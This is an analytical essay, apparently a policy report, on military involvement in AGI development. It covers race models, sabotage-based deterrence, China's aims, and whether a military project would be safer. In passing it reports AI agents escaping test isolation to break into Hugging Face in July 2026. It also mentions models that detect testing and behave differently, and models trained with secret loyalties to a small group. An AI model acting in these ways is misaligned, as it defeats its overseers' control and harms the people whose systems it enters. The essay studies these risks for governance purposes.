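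They argue that secrecy and military control would make the public lose trust in AI. They note that nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years, but that its association with weapons helped turn people against it. They also think a military crash programme would invite a construction race with China, which is very good at building power plants. They say much less about who would train the AGI itself, and their proposal could easily end up as large-scale support for companies that continue to compete.

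Chessen and Martell admit that a programme this size might seem unrealistic while the administration is trying to shrink the federal government. The closest existing programme, the Genesis Mission, is much narrower, but it gives the Department of Energy a head start if the government ever wants to run AGI development. The department already has supercomputers, scientists with security clearances and long experience with nuclear secrets, so the Pentagon would not be the automatic choice.

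CSIS proposes a more modest, supporting role for the Army, which would build and guard infrastructure while companies develop the models. For example, companies could put data centres on unused Army land. The Department of Energy is also interested in sites such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army built uranium plants during the Second World War.

The protection teams in this plan would combine counterintelligence agents, cyber specialists and data scientists. They would have to work with civilian agencies and respect the legal limits on military intelligence work involving Americans. They would also try to influence what rivals believe about the sites, to avoid speeding up an arms race. This seems the easiest of the proposals to carry out, because it doesn't require merging companies or creating a new agency. It could also expand gradually, because an Army team that controls access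 to a data centre has some power over the people who work there.

### An estimate by degree of involvement

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable but gives no probability, and Harris and Harris discuss what would happen if there were such a project. The estimates below are judgements about what will happen in the United States by the end of 2028, the last year in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

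| Military role | Position in late 2026 | Estimate for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of frontier developers | Already the case | Almost certain to continue |
| Funder of general AI research | Grants, of unclear total size | Almost certain, but small beside company spending |
| Protector of a developer's sites or weights | Federal policy favours government help with security | About even |
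| Supervisor that receives mandatory reports from AI contractors | A Senate bill would require them | More likely than not |
| Supervisor that can halt a training run | No specific power to do so | About one in ten |
| Leader of a national AGI project | Harrigan proposed a study | About one in 18 |

The last figure comes from multiplying three guesses. Suppose there is a one in three chance of a shock big enough to make Congress act, a one in three chance that the government responds with a single national project, and an even chance that the Pentagon leads it:

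1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18, or about 6%.

The third guess reflects the Department of Energy's strong claim to lead a national project. The calculation ignores the chance of a project without a shock, which seems small while Congress is so divided over defence spending. Someone who kept the third guess but put the chance of a shock at two in three, and of a national project afterwards at one in two, would get one in six. Aschenbrenner would put both of those chances close to certainty, so for him the main question is who would lead. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how Washington would react to a crisis, and there are few good precedents for that.

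There is too little evidence to give even a rough probability for China. Harris and Harris say that announced Chinese infrastructure investment, worth about $250 billion after adjusting for prices, could be the start of a coordinated superintelligence strategy. The investment could equally be for ordinary AI services. The Communist Party controls both the armed forces and the civilian state, so a national project would not have to be led by the military. The Party could run it through a ministry or favoured companies and give the PLA early access.

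### Signs of a coming project

Some developments would be visible well before a government announced a project, even if the work itself were secret:

- **Computing:** Congress funds the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Chips and networks built for training would raise the estimate much more than equipment for running finished models. If the Pentagon kept renting capacity from cloud companies, the estimate should fall.
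- **The NDAA:** The final law tells the Pentagon to study its own AGI project, or a later report names a site and a commander. A law limited to incident reports and faster purchasing would point the other way.
- **Priority and secrecy:** The defence secretary gives AI chips a DX rating, or Congress extends the rules for nuclear secrets to model weights. Either would make a project easier to run, although the government might also use these powers to support private companies.
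- **People:** Developers ask most of their research staff to obtain clearances, or dozens of senior researchers move to a guarded site. A few executives in uniform mean much less.
- **Company structure:** The government encourages rival developers to merge or share their chips, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. As long as the Pentagon keeps adding suppliers, it is not consolidating them into a project.
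- **A security failure:** Officials confirm that another state has stolen the weights of a leading model, or reveal a large AGI programme in China. If the administration then responded with more voluntary commitments, this would be strong evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast.
- **Civilian regulation:** Congress gives a civilian agency the power to inspect developers and stop dangerous training runs. This would probably lower the chance of a military project, because the government would have another way to act in a crisis.

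## Do military incentives produce a race, and does racing make AGI less safe?

A government may start an AGI project only because it fears what a rival would do with AGI. The rival sees the project and starts its own for the same reason. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind, and all of them end up worse off.

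The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI clearly meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in power-grid software for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, and the data centre looks the same either way. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence.

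The fear of a decisive strategic advantage makes the dilemma worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use Nick Bostrom's definition of such an advantage, a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". A state that falls behind in tanks can build more next year, but a state that expects its rival to gain this kind of lead thinks it has a deadline. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that this fear creates a classic arms race. He thinks governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership while privately comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, which is plausible but hard to check.

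### The case for racing

On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a state races if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals'. The case for doing this has four premises:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its rivals have none will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
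- A state's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
- Some other state is already racing, or probably will.

The argument needs all four premises. If AGI is decades away, or if nobody else is trying to build it, a state can take its time. The premise about advantage rests on the idea that AGI could do most human work, including research, so its owner would pull far ahead in economic output and science, and then in military power. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would then entrench its rule over everyone else.

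People who favour racing often accept that AGI is dangerous, but give several reasons to race anyway. Delay would postpone the cures and wealth that AGI could bring. Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and may need AI's help with their research, so slowing AI could slow alignment too. And if AI systems begin to improve AI, a small lead could quickly become enormous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3.

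### Replies to the case for racing

Alignment would not prevent most of the catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Besides deliberate misuse and war between rivals, they list two slower dangers. A series of disruptions could wear down societies until they collapse, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their institutions. Preventing these takes laws, treaties and new habits, which better models cannot speed up much.

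Nuclear weapons add to the danger. Swarms of autonomous weapons might attack command posts or missiles without crossing an obvious nuclear red line. AI might help intelligence agencies find submarines and missile launchers, and a government that merely suspected its own could be found might prepare its forces to launch at short notice. AI could also leave leaders less time to make decisions or call each other on a hotline, although a reliable system might help them avoid mistakes. Racing leaves governments less time to deal with these risks.

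Racing also weakens safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer compares the most capable system it can handle safely with the most capable system it has built. When tests show that its systems are about to exceed what it can handle safely, the developer has to stop. A developer that cannot stop without falling behind its rivals gains little from the tests.

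They make a similar point about time. If each generation of models normally lasts 12 months before a better one replaces it, and racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only six months to study each generation. Advocates of racing could answer that AI systems will soon do most of the research, so computing power will matter more than time. But a state that wants to finish first will be tempted to use that computing power to make its models more capable rather than to study them.

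The benefits of winning may also be smaller than they look. A state with AGI might easily overpower a rival that had only today's models, but not one whose models were a few months behind. To gain a decisive advantage, it would need a big lead and need to keep it while its rival stole model weights, trained its own models on the leader's outputs or sabotaged its data centres. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about half a year, despite a severe shortage of chips.

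Self-improving AI is the best reason to think that a half-year lead could be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that loses control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. Aguirre goes further, arguing that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. That is about as hard to establish as the opposite view, that the winner would stay in charge, but the case for racing depends on that opposite view.

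In light of these arguments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a state, in the case for racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the revised payoffs, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The numbers only show which outcomes are better than which, but they make it possible to see what the argument depends on. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

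5p > 3p + 1(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

So a state needs some confidence in its rival, though not certainty. This result depends mostly on the value of 5 assigned to mutual restraint, which represents the benefits of cooperation. If mutual restraint were still worth only 3, racing would never be worse than holding back and would sometimes be better. The case against racing is therefore much weaker if states cannot cooperate or check on each other.

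The 0 assigned to a rival's lone victory is also open to dispute, because it makes that outcome worse than any other, including a race between two states that carries a serious risk of human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this ranking and take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than foreign domination could conclude that the state should hold back even then.

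### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the same judgement into a mathematical model. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

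A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning would then be almost exactly s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if

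s − d ≤ (1 − e)s

es ≤ d

s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the leading team. When d is less than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e.

With a lead of 0.2, the risk changes a lot with enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
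|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Military incentives probably matter most through their effect on e, which is how bad a competitor thinks losing the race would be compared with a disaster. A company that loses to a competitor loses sales, whereas a government that expects the winner to dominate the world may think losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. Officials who describe AGI as a weapon can therefore make the race more dangerous even if they don't fund AGI.

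The formula also implies that US limits on selling AI chips to China might not reduce the risk. A larger lead lets the leader take more precautions, which is a reasonable argument for the limits. But if the limits doubled both the lead and the enmity, the risk would stay the same. They would also help only if the leader used its extra time for safety, which the model assumes but nobody can guarantee.

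### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For a maximum of 2 and total enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
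| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

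More surprisingly, development in the model is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut safety, while a team that knows nothing might cut it for no benefit. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

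This seems to contradict Sarah Kreps's view that the most dangerous situation is a long period in which no state knows how far its rivals have got, but she is worried about a different disaster. Nobody in the model can start a war out of fear or negotiate an agreement that depends on inspections, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model also assumes that there is only one race, with one winner, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that teams can't steal each other's work. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a developer may attract customers by making its models more reliable. If two teams are equally capable (d = 0), disaster is certain in the model even if they dislike each other only slightly, because the smallest cut in safety is enough to win, though no real developer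 could know that such a small cut would be enough. The model is useful for seeing which changes raise or lower the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also try to stop a race by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

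Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival close to building a superintelligence that could threaten its survival would secretly interfere with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it would launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because every capable state would expect this response, none would try to build such a system. To keep the threats under control, the proposal would have states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

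The armed forces and intelligence agencies would then have a large influence on AGI without building it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a superpower would probably threaten sabotage anyway if it thought a rival's AI lead was about to become insurmountable. If so, the practical choice is whether to agree on limits to these threats.

The most basic objection is that a state can't deter AI development it can't observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A state that watched only the biggest sites could also miss a discovery that let a smaller site catch up.

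It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A state might draw the line at a certain amount of computing power, at AI that does most AI research, or at a dangerous score on some test. Each would be hard to monitor from abroad, and AI progress has no single event as clear as a nuclear test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, made this objection in *Refining MAIM*. It also doubted that sabotage could hold back progress for long, because better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the size of the data centre that a project needs.

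Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, so a government could blame its rival for a bug. He regards MAIM as a prediction about how states will behave, and thinks that prediction is probably wrong because AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work.

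Escalation is the most serious problem with deterrence. If developers become good at stopping spies and cyberattacks, missile strikes may be the only way left to threaten a project. A government might then bomb a nuclear power because it wrongly believed a data centre there was training a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states would train their AI systems to fight and police a powerful enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. But a race carries a risk of nuclear war too, and they can't say which risk is greater. They think deterrence might give states a few years to find something better.

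### Does China's leadership want AGI?

In Washington, the claim that another state is racing to build AGI is mostly about China, and the public evidence for it is weak. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, looked at China's public rhetoric, investment and concentration of resources. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he concluded that none of these supported the view that China was racing to build AGI.

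China's official plans put more weight on wide use of AI than on reaching AGI. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers industry, public services and many other areas, but sets no date for AGI. The armed forces' known purchases also involve finished models.

Some evidence does point to Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or simply "general-purpose AI", and the short official summary doesn't make clear which was meant. Some companies are more explicit, including DeepSeek, whose founder has said that its goal is AGI. That does not make AGI the government's goal, but the government would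 not have to start from nothing if it decided to pursue it.

A shortage of chips makes the evidence harder to interpret. A government with about a sixteenth of America's AI computing power has good reason to emphasise using models, whatever it would prefer to do with more chips. Its plans may therefore be a better guide to what it is doing now than to what it wants. Most likely, the leadership mainly wants AI used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and would not want to be left without AGI if the United States were about to build it.

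In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that no AGI race was under way: governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models had open weights. Chinese companies still release open models, which would be odd in an all-out race between states. The American evidence has changed more, with the largest companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the administration asking for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. American companies are plainly racing each other, but it is much less clear that the American and Chinese governments are racing to AGI.

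### What the Pentagon said in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, but Pentagon officials did not. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that staying ahead in AI was probably one of the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that it must not lose this race. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported his remarks, citing Politico.

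On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the head of the department's AI office, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk. He accepted that AI had risks but said slowing down was the wrong way to deal with them. President Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States a few hours later.

Stanley's phrase is a fair objection to an American pause that China ignores, but not to a pause by both countries. On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, and he had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that AI which breaks into websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to anyone else, and that the department was good at assessing risks but had avoided doing so here.

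The officials may not have been talking about AGI. Stanley's examples were contracting, intelligence and logistics. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth likewise described a race to put AI to military use, and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. Since the passage is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, it doesn't show that he would accept a higher risk of losing control of AGI.

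The strategy could still affect safety. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". The 30 days start at public release, so a developer can test its model for as long as it likes beforehand. The deadline mostly puts pressure on the department's own testers, who have only a few weeks to find out how the model behaves in military work.

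Militaries can race to use AI without racing to build AGI. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a three-month lead in models can quickly disappear if the other side is better at using them in operations. If he is right, a military gains more from training its staff and connecting its data than from hurrying developers towards the next model. That would no longer be true if a future model gave its owner a decisive advantage, so the whole argument depends heavily on whether one would.

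The Pentagon spends too little on AI to be the main cause of competition between companies, which would race for customers anyway. Its officials may have more influence on regulation. When they say the country must not slow down, companies can repeat the argument to oppose rules they dislike for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on training with copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China.

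### Can belief in a race start one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that one state's racing can lead its rival to race, because it gives the rival a reason to fear defeat and may also convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. For example, a Chinese official who reads that the United States must not lose the AI race has no reliable way to know that the speaker meant logistics software. He may recommend an AGI project as a precaution, and American officials would then take the project as proof that they had been right.

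Mistaken beliefs have driven arms programmes before. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but an American intelligence mission found in late 1944 that Germany was far from having one. The project continued anyway, and the Soviet Union sped up its own work after the United States bombed Hiroshima. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

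Restraint by one country has also failed to produce restraint in its rival. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anyone who expects a rival to hold back on AGI if the United States does needs to explain why AGI would be different from biological weapons.

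The size of the data centres is probably the best reason to think the United States has less need to race on suspicion alone. Soviet scientists could hide their work in laboratories that looked civilian, but a Chinese attempt to train frontier models on the American scale would be much harder to hide. The United States would have a reasonable chance of noticing before the attempt succeeded. That chance would shrink if AGI came to need far less computing power, or if spies could steal the weights.

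## Would a military project be safer than private development?

A government AGI project could probably guard its models better than a company can, and it could stop work without losing customers. It would also operate largely in secret and give a very powerful system to people who already command an army. Most writers on the question compare companies with a government project in general, so with each argument it helps to ask what difference military control would make.

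Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated the dangers of a US national project and of lightly regulated private development:

| Danger | US national project | Lightly regulated companies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting bad outcomes, such as a global dictatorship | High | Medium |

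Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and would prefer an international halt, so they favour neither a military project nor private development. The ratings are their own judgements. They also assume that the military project would race to control AI development worldwide. A project with a more modest aim would presumably be less likely to start a war.

### Protecting the weights

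A national project's clearest advantage is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A single project would have that help from the start, and it would have fewer separate security systems that could fail.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons why a single project's security advantage might not last. A single project is a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew bigger than all the separate projects combined, it would also have more people and buildings to watch. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to protect the model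 weights from other thieves than from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

The military has lost secrets too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Within weeks attackers used one in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted hospitals across England. The government could also protect several companies' weights without owning any of the companies, so the risk of theft is a better argument for government help than for military control.

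### Freedom to slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind. Merging the American developers would remove several close rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that the least careful company would benefit. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer gets ahead.

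But a regulator could impose the same threshold on every American company. Forethought also points out that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

China would remain a rival either way. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Stopping a project that Congress had funded to beat China would also be politically hard.

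That would probably be even harder under the current Department of Defense. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls "cycle time and adoption rates" decisive variables, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. His AI office has to report at least monthly on how fast it puts AI into service, according to Air University. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department now measures success by adoption speed instead of reliability. Officials who had built their careers on getting finished models into service quickly would probably bring the same habits to an AGI project.

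### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's nuclear reactors are the best evidence that a military can run a dangerous technology safely. At the end of 2024 the Navy was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The department's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* claims that no American vessel has ever had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment.

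The department helps run the programme, so it is hardly neutral. But the White House budget office gave the programme its highest rating in 2005, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*. The record also covers only harm from the reactors, so it leaves out the 1963 sinking of the submarine *Thresher* with 129 people aboard. The submarine probably sank because a pipe failed and the reactor shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface.

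One office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, and for choosing and training the people who run it. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for more than 30 years, interviewed every officer himself. Military discipline alone doesn't explain the result, because other military reactor programmes did much worse. An experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961 and killed its three operators. The same year, a cooling failure aboard the Soviet submarine K-19 gave several sailors fatal doses of radiation.

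### Nuclear weapons accidents

The US military's record with nuclear weapons is much less reassuring. The Department of Defense has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a socket that punctured a missile's fuel tank, and the resulting explosion killed an airman and threw the warhead out of its silo.

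Some near misses involved no crash. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that they carried nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

Good engineering is part of the reason none of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. But the Air Force accepted risks that the reactor programme could usually avoid. It wanted weapons ready to use at once, so for years it kept armed bombers in the air, whereas the Navy can keep a ship in port if its reactor isn't ready. An AGI project that feared a rival was about to finish would face the same kind of pressure as the bomber crews' commanders.

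### What AGI development would lack

The Navy's reactors benefit from clear standards, inspection and well-understood physics. The importance of the physics is easy to miss. A rough statistical rule is that if an accident has not happened in *n* trials, its rate is probably below 3/*n*. For the Navy's reactors this gives

3 ÷ 7,600 ≈ 0.0004,

or one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power plants, requires designs with an expected rate of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. So even the Navy's excellent record cannot prove on its own that its reactors meet the civilian standard. Engineers trust them largely because they can calculate how a reactor will behave.

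The Manhattan Project had the same advantage. Its physicists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the decision to go ahead as an example of how fear of rivals can make people very willing to take risks. But the physicists could at least calculate that ignition was extremely unlikely. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a model more capable than its makers, and the model may detect when it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

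AGI also has no agreed safety standard comparable to a maximum rate of meltdowns. Independent inspection would be easier to create, but few people outside the companies are qualified to do it. Even the Navy's arrangement is only partly independent. Examiners from outside a ship test its crew, and the programme answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, but no civilian regulator licenses its reactors.

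Private developers lack a safety record like the Navy's. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in what was meant to be isolation. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause shows that a company can stop briefly despite competition, but it is weak evidence that one would stop for a year. A military laboratory might isolate its agents better, but it would also have more reason to train them to break into other people's systems.

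### Outside scrutiny

The public learned about the break-in within days because Hugging Face disclosed it. If agents from a classified military project carried out a similar break-in, the government could press the victim to keep quiet, and the project's own staff could go to prison for talking about it.

A military project would still have official auditors. The Department of Defense's inspector general investigates dangers to public health and safety and must by law report to Congress twice a year, with public versions that leave out sensitive material. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that such auditors have the technical skill to judge an AGI project. She also sees a gap in the protection of whistleblowers who work for government contractors. The protection covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely a disaster is.

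Companies are secretive too, and largely decide what outside testers may see. But their employees can move to a competitor, their customers can test the product, and their rivals have the skill and motive to expose problems. A national project would remove most of those rivals, and a military one would also restrict the employees.

### The charge of lowered safety thresholds

Military secrecy can also worsen AI's existing safety problems. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers and AI safety organisations have used the idea of an arms race with China to weaken standards that defence and nuclear engineers already had. Corporate secrecy hides how a model was built, and military classification hides how it is used.

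They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in ordinary life.

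Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular systems. The strictest of four common levels allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while the loosest allows up to one failure in ten. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its threshold in a particular job and setting.

Khlaaf and West say that AI developers still use the term but have dropped much of the method. A developer may claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or saying what probability of one would be acceptable. General benchmarks also lack the specific requirements that an aviation authority uses to approve an aircraft design. A high score on puzzles, for example, doesn't show that a model can identify a military target. As an example of the danger, Khlaaf and West cite Israel's use of AI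 to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

This is a strong criticism of rushing today's models into military use. It is less clear how to apply their method to AGI, because a system that can do most kinds of work doesn't have one job or setting for which engineers can list the hazards. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West also dismissed the danger of AI acting autonomously against its makers as speculative, a position that is harder to defend after the Hugging Face incident.

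They want the armed forces to keep traditional military safety standards, which are stricter than those of AI developers, so their argument does not imply that companies would build AGI more safely. A military project that really applied these standards to AGI might have to stop almost immediately, because nobody could show that the system met them.

### The goals given to the system

Companies want to attract customers and avoid scandal, so they usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The same incentives can lead them to build models that flatter users or keep them online longer. A military wants a model to follow lawful orders, which may include orders to deceive an enemy, break into a network or help kill people.

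Khlaaf and West point out that engineers normally count harm from a system's intended purpose as a safety problem too. Training a model to deceive enemy officials might also make it harder to ensure that it never deceives its own operators.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, but a model trained to obey every command would not refuse them. The military could train its model to do so, but it would have to decide which orders count as illegal. The difference between military and private developers may be shrinking anyway, since companies already make versions of their models with fewer restrictions for military customers.

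### Concentration of power and the risk of a coup

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken this protection. Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to appear to serve the government while it actually serves a small group. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill and access to discover this.

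A single project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Companies that compete for customers have to make good models widely available, which gives the rest of society some of the same capabilities. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself and its allies in government.

Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and forbidding the project by law to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these safeguards would be government policies, which a project with enormous power might ignore, whereas a private developer has to sell its products to survive.

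Military command makes this danger worse because the project's leaders would control both the AI and the usual means of stopping a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse lists a coup by project insiders among the crises to plan for and says that stopping one may require military intervention, but that would not help much if the plotters were the officers in charge.

Private companies could also concentrate power. A developer that automated AI research first might pull far ahead. Forethought suggests that the leader could be required to sell competitors the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, to prevent this. Such sales would limit its lead but put more copies of powerful models at risk of theft.

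### Should there be only one Western project?

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls this very uncertain and says it could change its mind if only a single project could keep its weights secure, if governments failed to regulate companies that are racing each other, if China could not speed up in response, or if someone designed safeguards that could control a single project.

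The conclusion depends partly on how likely each disaster is. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who did the analysis, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher may accept more concentrated power in exchange for even a small reduction in that risk.

The number of projects could matter for another reason. Suppose that each of five companies independently has a 5% chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

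1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

On these numbers, a single project would be safer as long as its own risk was below 23%. But the companies use similar methods, so their risks aren't independent. All five may fail together if a shared method is unsafe, or succeed together if it is safe. The advantage of having only one project would then be much smaller.

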